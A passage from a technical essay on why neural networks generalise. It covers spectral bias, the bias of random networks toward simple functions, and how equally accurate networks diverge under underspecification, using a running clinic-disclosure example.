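Neither Adam nor weight decay would settle the clinic's case. The two weights in that case receive the same gradient, so Adam moves them by the same amount. Weight decay shrinks their difference towards zero but does not change its sign, so the verdicts stay the same. Das and colleagues also compare average accuracies, but two networks with the same average can still disagree about individual images.

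### How fast each part of the error disappears

A network with hidden layers is not linear in its weights. If it is very wide, however, each weight may move so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting point stays accurate. Researchers call this the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime, after a function that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, the kernel is

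κ(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′),

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output at *x* changes with each weight. The kernel measures how far a step that corrects the output at *x*′ also moves the output at *x*. In the clinic's linear model, ∇*f*(*x*) is simply the input. A granted request has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 − 1 = 0 with a request that has consent but a non-staff requester. Correcting the first therefore leaves the second exactly where it was.

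With many inputs, corrections overlap, and it helps to split the error into patterns that a training step shrinks without changing their shape. These are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which says how strongly the corrections reinforce one another along that pattern. With a learning rate of η, one step multiplies the error along pattern *i* by 1 − ηλᵢ, so after *t* steps the share that remains is

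(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ.

The table gives this share for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Eigenvalue | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After 100 steps, the first pattern is almost gone from the error, while 90% of the third remains. Stopping there gives a function made almost entirely of large-eigenvalue patterns. The clinic's log has one pattern with an eigenvalue of 2, which determines *w*₁ + *w*₂. The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ belongs in the last row of the table.

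The eigenvalues still matter when training continues until the network fits every example. Producing an amount *c* of a pattern requires a movement of the weights whose squared length is *c*²/λ. The fit nearest to the start is therefore the one with the smallest total of

*c*₁²/λ₁ + *c*₂²/λ₂ + …,

counting from the function that the network computed before training. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.01 costs a hundred times as much as an equal amount of one with an eigenvalue of 1. Between the training points, where the examples impose nothing, the network uses the cheaper patterns as far as it can. This sum comes closest to the written cost function of a logic learner, but its terms depend on the architecture, the data and the starting weights.

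### Why slow patterns have large eigenvalues

Suppose eight training points lie on a ring, and the kernel is such that correcting the output at any point by 1 also moves the outputs of its two neighbours by 0.5.

- If the error is +1 everywhere, each point receives its own correction and half of each neighbour's, for a total of 2.
- If the errors run +1, +1, −1, −1 around the ring, each point has one neighbour of either sign. Their effects cancel, and the total is 1.
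- If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, both neighbours work against the point's own correction, and the total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The faster the error changes from point to point, the more the corrections cancel and the longer training takes to remove it. This tendency to fit slowly varying parts of a target before rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias.

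Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. If the inputs lie on a sphere, the kernel depends only on the angle between them. If they are also evenly spread, its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly. On a sphere in *d* + 1 dimensions, their bounds on the eigenvalues fall as *d*^(1−*k*) for even degrees *k* much smaller than *d*, and as *k*^(−*d*−1) for degrees much larger than *d*. With *d* = 10, going from degree 2 to degree 4 divides the bound by 100. Learning patterns with small eigenvalues also requires more examples and a wider network.

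Their network has no bias terms, and its eigenvalues are zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards. In the lazy regime it can learn a pattern of degree 4 but not one of degree 3, so the order of learning does not follow smoothness perfectly. Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points from a target that mixed degrees 1, 2 and 4. The error at degree 1 disappeared first and that at degree 4 last, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. Lower degrees also came first under three uneven input distributions, for which the harmonics are no longer the exact eigenfunctions.

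### The early experiments

Researchers observed the effect before they could derive it. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), and at about the same time Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, using 200 evenly spaced points and 80,000 training steps. Averaged over ten runs, the network reproduced the low frequencies first. It still did so when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, which gave the fast waves a much larger share of the initial error.

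They then looked for the same order in images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to tell two digits apart and added a wave to the correct labels as noise. A slowly varying wave damaged the network's performance on clean labels. A rapidly varying wave hardly affected the best score, because the network fitted the true labels first, after about 200 steps in one run, and began to fit the noise only later. The bias protected the network from the noise until then, but further training undid the benefit.

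Another of their experiments shows that spectral bias can leave much of a network's function undetermined. They placed the training points on a flower-shaped curve with twenty petals and trained networks to predict the sign of a rapid wave along it. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but classified large areas of the surrounding plane differently. More petals made rapid waves easier to learn, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a crinkled curve.

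Photographs have too many dimensions for a full frequency analysis, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two indirect measures in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. The first extended the label-noise test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The networks fitted low-frequency noise almost at once but never fitted noise above a certain frequency in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily. The second measure was how rapidly a network's output changed as one photograph was gradually blended into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps.

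The blending test gave more complicated results. As training went on, the output on CIFAR-10 became smoother between two images of the same class and changed more sharply between images of different classes. This difference was larger in the more accurate of the six networks and in networks trained on more data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, changes between classes again became sharper, but changes within a class became smoother for some architectures and slightly sharper for others. An accurate classifier apparently needs high frequencies at the borders between classes, so "low overall frequency" poorly describes what training achieves.

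### Networks that learn features, and transformers

The derivation above assumes that the weights hardly move. In most practical networks the hidden layers change substantially during training, which researchers call feature learning, and the kernel changes with them. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, offer evidence that the order of learning can survive this. They approximate a kernel's eigenfunctions by polynomials of the data, with eigenvalues

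λ = *c*ₖ × γ₁^*a*₁ × γ₂^*a*₂ × ….

Here γ₁ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most, γ₂ the variance along the next, and so on. The exponents give the polynomial's degree in each direction, *k* is the total degree and *c*ₖ is a constant that depends on the kernel. Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases and found it accurate enough on real images to predict test errors. They then trained ordinary multilayer networks in the feature-learning regime on a large set of CIFAR-like images, and the networks learned the polynomials in the order the formula predicts.

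The formula also makes "slowly varying" more precise. Other things being equal, networks first learn functions that vary along the directions in which the data vary most. In the clinic's log, consent and staff always change together, so the variance is 2 along their shared direction and 0 along the direction that separates them, which therefore has an eigenvalue of zero. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for very deep networks and treats the preference for low frequencies as a special case. Its worked example changes the features computed from the input so that the network learns frequencies near a chosen value before the lowest ones.

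Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, read sequences of discrete symbols, for which frequency is a less natural measure. Researchers often use sensitivity instead, which is the number of input bits whose reversal would change the output, averaged over all inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of sequence network that shows less preference for low sensitivity. They reversed some input bits at random during training and then tested the networks on clean inputs. When the task was to report the majority among a few relevant bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. When the labels came from a random function of a few bits, transformers usually failed to learn it. They scored close to the best possible on noisy held-out data, but with a simpler function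 than the one that had generated the labels. The clinic's four hypotheses all have a sensitivity of exactly 1, so a preference for low sensitivity would not favour any of them over the others.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a similar trade-off between transformers and plain multilayer networks. Both had to report whether an odd number of bits in a hidden half of the input were on, sometimes with wrong labels in the data. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but had trouble with longer inputs, on which the plain networks improved steadily as the data grew. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and learning rates, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

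### What can weaken or reverse the preference

Spectral bias depends heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted input. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with a "Hat" function that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. They first analysed a one-layer model with fixed inner weights. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as *n*⁴ with *n* ReLU units, which is on the order of 100 million for 100 units, but stays bounded with suitably scaled Hat units. A ReLU unit affects the output for every input beyond its threshold, so corrections spread widely and cancel for rapid patterns, as on the ring. A Hat unit affects the output only over a short interval, so there is little cancellation.

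They then repeated the ten-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues. The ReLU network's training loss was still about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while Hat networks reached 10⁻²² after 800. The Hat networks had different starting weights and learning rates, but a gap that large, which was predicted from the eigenvalues, is hard to attribute to tuning. The comparison covers only how fast the networks fit the training points, and a network that fits them quickly may still do badly between them.

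Transformers respond to the same kind of change. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the non-linear functions inside a small transformer with curves optimised for one task at a time. They then froze the curves and trained new networks with them. The new networks learned two to three times faster on four-digit addition and nested arithmetic. On some tasks, the accuracy of standard transformers had varied greatly between random starts, which Teney and colleagues read as a sign of underspecification. The optimised curves removed that variation. A curve tuned to one task often did worse than the standard design on another. Each curve therefore supplied a preference that suited its task, as a well-chosen language bias does for a logic learner.

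How the inputs are coded also affects which functions training favours, as the clinic's units showed. Engineers who want a network to reproduce fine detail often replace each coordinate with a set of sine and cosine waves. According to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), such codings concentrate the kernel on a tunable band of frequencies. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) added an attention mechanism that weights the waves according to the input. Their network learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks with the same waves.

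Training time matters too, since (1 − ηλ)ᵗ approaches zero as t grows for any positive eigenvalue λ if the learning rate η is small enough. A network trained to convergence can fit high frequencies, including noise in the labels. A high frequency may therefore be missing because the model cannot represent it well or because training has not yet fitted it. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) separates these two explanations. It proves that low frequencies are learned first, but only under stated conditions and for models that are linear in their parameters.

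### The case that this bias suits natural data

The best argument for relying on spectral bias is that photographs and many other natural signals have most of their energy in low frequencies, while random errors are spread over all frequencies. A learner that fits slowly varying patterns first will therefore learn mostly signal before it learns much noise. Similar photographs should also usually get the same label. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks learned label noise most readily when it varied along the low spatial frequencies that dominate natural images, but they could not determine whether the data or the convolutional architecture was responsible.

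Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested the argument directly by searching for activation functions that generalise better than ReLU. On four standard image-classification datasets, they found almost no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant very similar to GELU, which engineers already used widely. This is strong evidence that the usual bias is close to a local optimum for such images. It does not show that the bias is necessary, because a search starting from a flat function found wave-like activations that did equally well. In their own tests, Hong and colleagues found that the Hat function removes spectral bias, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it improved accuracy on images.

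The advantage disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept the images but had the networks output the class as a number, such as the value of a digit. Networks then did clearly better with learned activation functions, which allowed them to compute more complex functions. Learned activation functions also helped on 16 tabular datasets, closing the gap with decision trees, which often outperform standard networks on such data. In a table, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. In the clinic's log, for example, a single change from "staff" to "not staff" may be enough to turn a lawful disclosure into a breach.

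## Choosing by architecture: why most settings of a network's weights give simple functions

A neural network starts with random weights, which already compute some function before training. Some researchers hold that this starting point explains more about what networks learn than gradient descent does. If the great majority of weight settings give simple functions, then almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will tend to produce a simple function. To test the idea, these researchers draw weights at random many times, without training, and count how often each function results.

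### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) name the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function that the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions occupy far more of the weight space than others. P(*f*) is the probability that randomly drawn weights yield the function *f*.

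We can calculate P(*f*) exactly for the clinic, using the single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* that could represent all four hypotheses. We code the features as +1 and −1, and draw the weights and the threshold independently from the same normal distribution. The unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two features, all except "exactly one of consent and staff" and its opposite.

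| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on one feature or none: the consent rule, the staff rule, their opposites, "always disclose", "never disclose" | 6 | 10.8% |
| Depend on both: "consent and staff", "consent or staff", and six variants with a feature reversed | 8 | 4.4% |

The unit computes the consent rule whenever *w*₁ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of *w*₂ and *t*. It computes "consent and staff" only when *t* falls between the difference of the two weights and their sum. Random weights produce each one-condition rule about two and a half times as often as "consent and staff", even though nobody built that preference into the unit.

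### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

With more features, we need a general measure of complexity to say which functions are likely. A function of yes-or-no features can be written as a string of its outputs, one for each combination of inputs. If the clinic lists its inputs in the order "neither, staff only, consent only, both", the consent rule is 0011 and the staff rule is 0101. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list itself.

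Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived a bound for a wide class of input-output maps, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to networks:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*).

The idea behind the bound is that a probable function must have a short description. As in minimum message length, an ideal code encodes *f* in −log₂ P(*f*) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture can work out the probabilities, build the code and decode the function. A program for *f* therefore needs only the −log₂ P(*f*) bits that encode it and a description of the architecture, which is short and the same for every *f*. So K(*f*) is at most −log₂ P(*f*) plus a constant, and rearranging gives the bound with *a* = 1.

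The constant *a* sets how steeply the ceiling falls as complexity increases. Twenty extra bits of complexity lower it by a factor of about a million when *a* = 1, and about a thousand when *a* = 0.5. The constant *b* raises or lowers the ceiling by the same factor for every function. Both constants depend on the network and the measure of complexity, but not on *f*. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) roughly estimates *a* as the logarithm of the number of functions the network can produce, divided by the highest complexity among them.

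No algorithm can compute K for every string, so experimenters mostly use Lempel-Ziv compression as a substitute. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into the fewest pieces it can build from what came before. The string 010101… splits into three pieces: a 0, a 1, and one long repetition. For a string of 128 digits, the score is the number of pieces times log₂ 128 = 7, averaged over reading forwards and backwards. At that length, 010101… scores 21, and a constant string gets the minimum of 7. The method finds repetition but misses other regularities. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, yet they compress no better than random digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Lempel-Ziv scores correlate with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, but they call the question of when such substitutes can be trusted a deep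 open problem.

The bound also doesn't show whether a network has any bias, because it only sets an upper limit on each function's probability. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the argument establishes the direction of a bias only on the assumption that one exists, and that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity at large values. We need experiments or a separate proof to establish whether real networks are biased, and how strongly.

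### Sampling networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. The team drew ten billion settings of the weights from one distribution and ten million from each of several others, and recorded the function each setting produced.

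If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked by frequency, they followed Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on:

P(*r*) = 1 / (*r* × ln 2¹²⁸),

where *r* is the rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. Extended to the last of the 2¹²⁸ functions, it implies that P(*f*) spans some 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can show a range of ten orders at most. Changing the distribution of the weights hardly altered the curve.

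Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relation in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, but they had to approximate the probabilities and use a different measure of complexity.

### A proof for the simplest network

The bound does not prove that bias exists in any particular case, but Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved it for a single unit without a threshold, with inputs coded as 0 and 1 and weights equally likely to be positive or negative. Let *T* be the number of possible inputs that the unit classifies as positive. With *n* features, every value of *T* from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

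To see why, suppose the weights on the clinic's two features have sizes 2 and 1. Their signs can be ++, +−, −+ or −−, which give a yes to three, two, one and none of the four inputs respectively. The four patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different *T*. The proof shows that this holds for any sizes and any number of features.

Far more functions have a middling *T* than an extreme one, so each middling function gets a smaller share of the probability. With seven features, only one function outputs no for every input, and its probability is 1/128. Seven functions output yes for exactly one input, and their average probability is 1/896. Mingard and colleagues call functions that nearly always give the same output "low-entropy", and they prove that for very wide networks the bias toward them grows with every ReLU layer added.

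In the clinic example, a rule with lower entropy can have more conditions. The rule "consent or staff" discloses on three of the four inputs, and this unit produces it with probability 1/4. It produces "consent" alone and "staff" alone with probability 1/8 each, and it cannot produce "consent and staff". The earlier unit, which had a threshold and a different coding, gave "consent or staff" a lower probability than either one-condition rule.

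### What happens when the bias is weakened

Sampling shows that untrained ReLU networks favour simple functions, but not that this bias is why trained ones predict well. Something else about the network could be responsible, and the bias is hard to change in a ReLU network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies the bias by replacing ReLU with tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and drawing the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8. In deep tanh networks, small weights produce an ordered regime, where similar inputs grow more alike from layer to layer, while large weights produce a chaotic regime, where small differences grow. The preference for simple functions weakens as networks move further into the chaotic regime.

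Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven inputs. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it got every answer right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with σ = 1 did far better than the one with σ = 8 when the target function was simple. The gap narrowed as the targets grew more complex, and both networks failed on very complex targets. The σ = 1 network usually learned functions simpler than the target, and the σ = 8 network usually learned more complex ones.

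The size of the gap is surprising, because the σ = 8 network is still heavily biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produces the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(*f*) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls as 2^(−αK) with α even a little below 1, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them. The table shows this for α = 0.8, with all values relative to those at complexity 20.

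| Complexity | Number of functions | Each function, α = 1 | All together, α = 1 | Each function, α = 0.8 | All together, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 | 2⁻³² | 256 |
| 100 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 65,536 |

In the σ = 1 network, the preference for simple functions almost exactly offsets the number of complex ones. Even a large preference for simplicity may therefore be too weak to outweigh their number.

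Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict which functions training would find, without training any networks. Bayes' rule combines a prior, here P(*f*), with a likelihood, the probability of the training labels if *f* is the true function. When a network must fit every example, the likelihood is 1 for functions that do and 0 for the rest. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to functions that fit every example and rescaled to total 1. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits a random training set of *m* examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs fits them all about 1.6% of the time, and one that is wrong on a single input does so about 61% of the time.

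There are too many functions to do this one by one, so they grouped the functions by complexity. For each level, they multiplied the prior probability of the whole group by the average survival rate of its five most accurate members. The products gave a predicted distribution of complexities, which they compared with the distribution from 1,000 training runs. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ, for three targets and for several sizes of training set. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five changed little. Since the calculation involves no gradients, this is good evidence that the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the architecture. But the calculation predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function of that complexity the network will learn.

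In another experiment, they discarded every learned function above a complexity cap, much as the logic learner Popper rejects programs above a given length. The random learner's error grew steadily as they raised the cap above the complexity of the target. The error of the σ = 1 network barely changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, larger σ and more layers again made tanh networks less accurate, and random labels in the training data again narrowed the gap in accuracy. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate likelihoods for problems of that size, so they argue from the similarity to the earlier results. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect biases from training to matter more for the separate question of how to improve a network that already generalises.

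### Deep learning as a search for short programs

If random weights tend to produce functions with short descriptions, a trained network may amount to a short program. Furman (2026) sets out this hypothesis in *Deep learning as program synthesis* and describes it as common among researchers at leading AI companies but seldom written down. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, but Furman proposes that deep learning achieves something similar by other means, which would make it related to rule induction.

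Furman's best evidence comes from researchers who worked out how trained networks compute their answers. In one case, a small transformer learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100%. By then, its weights placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles using trigonometric identities. Both the memorised table and the trigonometric method fitted the training pairs, so the pairs alone did not determine which one the network would end up using. Furman notes that the deciding factor was weight decay, which the engineers had added to the training. The example therefore shows a network arriving at a compact algorithm, but it gives little evidence about whether the architecture itself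 favours such algorithms.

He concedes that such clean results are rare and names two gaps in the theory. Programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, so nobody can yet say exactly which weights correspond to which program. And nobody has explained how small local steps could find short programs, when every known direct search for them takes exponential time.

Readers discussing *Deep learning as program synthesis* gave examples of the second gap. One recalled an experiment in which a network had to report whether an odd number of *k* simple image tests came out positive. Learning stalled at about *k* = 4, but reached about *k* = 20 when the network was given labels for the individual tests. Training had failed to find a solution even though a short program for it existed. Furman added a stronger example, pseudorandom functions. These have short programs, but cryptographers design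 them so that no fast procedure can tell their outputs from random ones, so no practical training run could learn them. A learner that sampled weights at random until they fitted the data would eventually find them. This limits how far P(*f*) can stand in for training.

Another commenter doubted that "short program" was the right description, because all settings of one architecture have the same number of weights, and so the same length, and because predictions on new cases depend only on the function. Furman replied that a network can contain a smaller effective program, for instance when some units never switch on. He argued that gradient descent acts on that program rather than on the function, so two networks that compute the same function can develop differently under further training.

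Like Muhlstein, commenters also objected that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function. They added that a universal preference for simplicity is hard to reconcile with how much accuracy depends on the architecture and on training with altered copies of the data. A researcher trained in program synthesis found the thesis almost trivial and asked what else networks could be doing. The first two objections seem to me harder to answer, because they concern what the hypothesis predicts.

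### Simplicity as a property of particular designs

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks of different architectures random weights and evaluated them on a grid of points. They measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce them, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely, and complexity depended strongly on the network's architecture.

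| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of units per layer | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activation functions |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer | | Multiplying signals together, as attention does |

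ReLU networks were the exception to two of these entries, giving simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex, which fits what Mingard and colleagues saw in the chaotic regime. Teney and colleagues also built a network of sine units with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. It could be trained like any other network, but they describe it as practically useless.

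The claim that neural networks are biased toward simple functions is therefore too broad. Engineers kept the designs that worked on their problems, and most of those designs have this bias. In an untrained GPT-2, an early large language model, the bias also depended on the activation function. The model's random output was fairly repetitive by default, more repetitive with ReLU, and less with tanh or sine.

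The preference carries over to trained networks, where it can be a handicap. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation.

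Their experiment with coloured digits is closest to the clinic's problem. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and in training both the digit and the colour matched the label. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour. At an intermediate setting of the same constant, they relied more on the digit, and at higher settings their accuracy on the digit fell again. The data were identical throughout, so changing a constant with no obvious connection to digits or colours changed which of the two hypotheses the network favoured.

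### What the prior leaves open

Even a strong prior only makes some functions more likely than others, without selecting a single one. In the experiment with 64 training examples, training the σ = 1 network from 1,000 random starts produced many different functions, all of which fitted the data.

Of the units drawn at random for the clinic, with a threshold and features coded as +1 and −1, about 30% fit the log. Restricting the prior to those gives the posterior:

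| Hypothesis | Share of the units that fit the log |
|---|---|
| Consent | 36% |
| Staff | 36% |
| Consent and staff | 14% |
| Consent or staff | 14% |

Popper's cost function rules out the last two entirely, and so does gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss. Random sampling can still return them, with lower probability, so it does not reproduce training exactly even in a case this small. Valle Pérez and colleagues found closer agreement in their seven-input network, where the probability that training would return a particular function roughly matched its probability under an approximation to random sampling. The match became much worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights.

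More requests of the kinds already in the log would not change the four shares. Two units drawn independently from those that fit the log would follow different rules about 71% of the time.

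## Leaving the choice unmade: evidence that equally accurate networks diverge

Architecture and gradient descent make some functions more likely than others, but several can remain possible. D'Amour and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy does not distinguish between these functions, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the network learns. The result can therefore depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Engineers usually pick the seed for convenience. D'Amour and colleagues claim that such choices affect how finished models behave in new settings, and that the problem is widespread in practical machine learning.

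Their epidemic model shows the mechanism most clearly. Early infections determine only the growth rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the infectious period, so gradient descent has to start from a guess at both. A small increase in β raises the growth rate by the same amount, but an equal increase in *D* raises it by only 1/*D*² times as much. At *D* = 5, each training step therefore changes *D* 25 times less than β. Training corrects the growth rate almost entirely by changing β and leaves *D* close to the initial guess.

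Guessing two days or ten therefore produces roughly the two earlier forecasts, with peaks of 5% and 30% of the population. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside evidence, such as how the virus develops in patients and how often people meet.

D'Amour and colleagues also derive the effect for very wide networks with a random, fixed first layer and a minimum-norm second layer. Two such networks with different first layers have the same error on ordinary data, but someone who knows the first layer of one can find a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples that network's error and hardly changes the other's.

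### Retraining with only the seed changed

Nobody can list all the near-optimal predictors for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample a few. They train the same model several times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. Then they run stress tests, which are designed to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. A stress test may compare accuracy across groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

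A spread in the stress-test scores is not enough to show underspecification, so they check three properties of it:

- **Size.** The spread should be large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with the differences between other designs.
- **Unpredictability.** If the models with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, an engineer could simply choose those. D'Amour and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.
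- **Systematic differences.** Some models must really be better or worse at the task, because luck alone produces some spread on any finite test.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning BERT-base, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times on a small dataset of paired sentences. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a specific task.) The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The paper estimates that the standard deviation would have been only 0.21 points on unlimited data from the same source, so most of the apparent differences between runs came from the particular test set.

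The clinic's linear model would pass all three checks. If we trained fifty copies from small random weights, about half would learn the staff rule, but all fifty would score perfectly on held-out data, so we could not tell from the scores which copies had learned it.

The protocol can detect underspecification but not measure its full extent. Changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set, and D'Amour and colleagues expect varying the optimiser, the learning rate or the coding of the data to reveal much more.

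### Photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs, 30 times from the same weights. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation, here at their highest intensity, to ImageNet's test photographs. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

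| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart. ImageNet has 50,000 test photographs, so chance would account for a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, since the confidence interval for the correlation with each corruption score included zero.

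Two networks can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. The increase is weaker evidence of divergence under a shift than it looks, because the networks also made far more mistakes on ObjectNet and so had more opportunities to differ. The ratio of disagreement to error was 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet, so disagreement grew only slightly faster than error. The 16% is perhaps more striking, because those photographs came from the training distribution and the two networks had practically the same score on them.

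### Medical predictions

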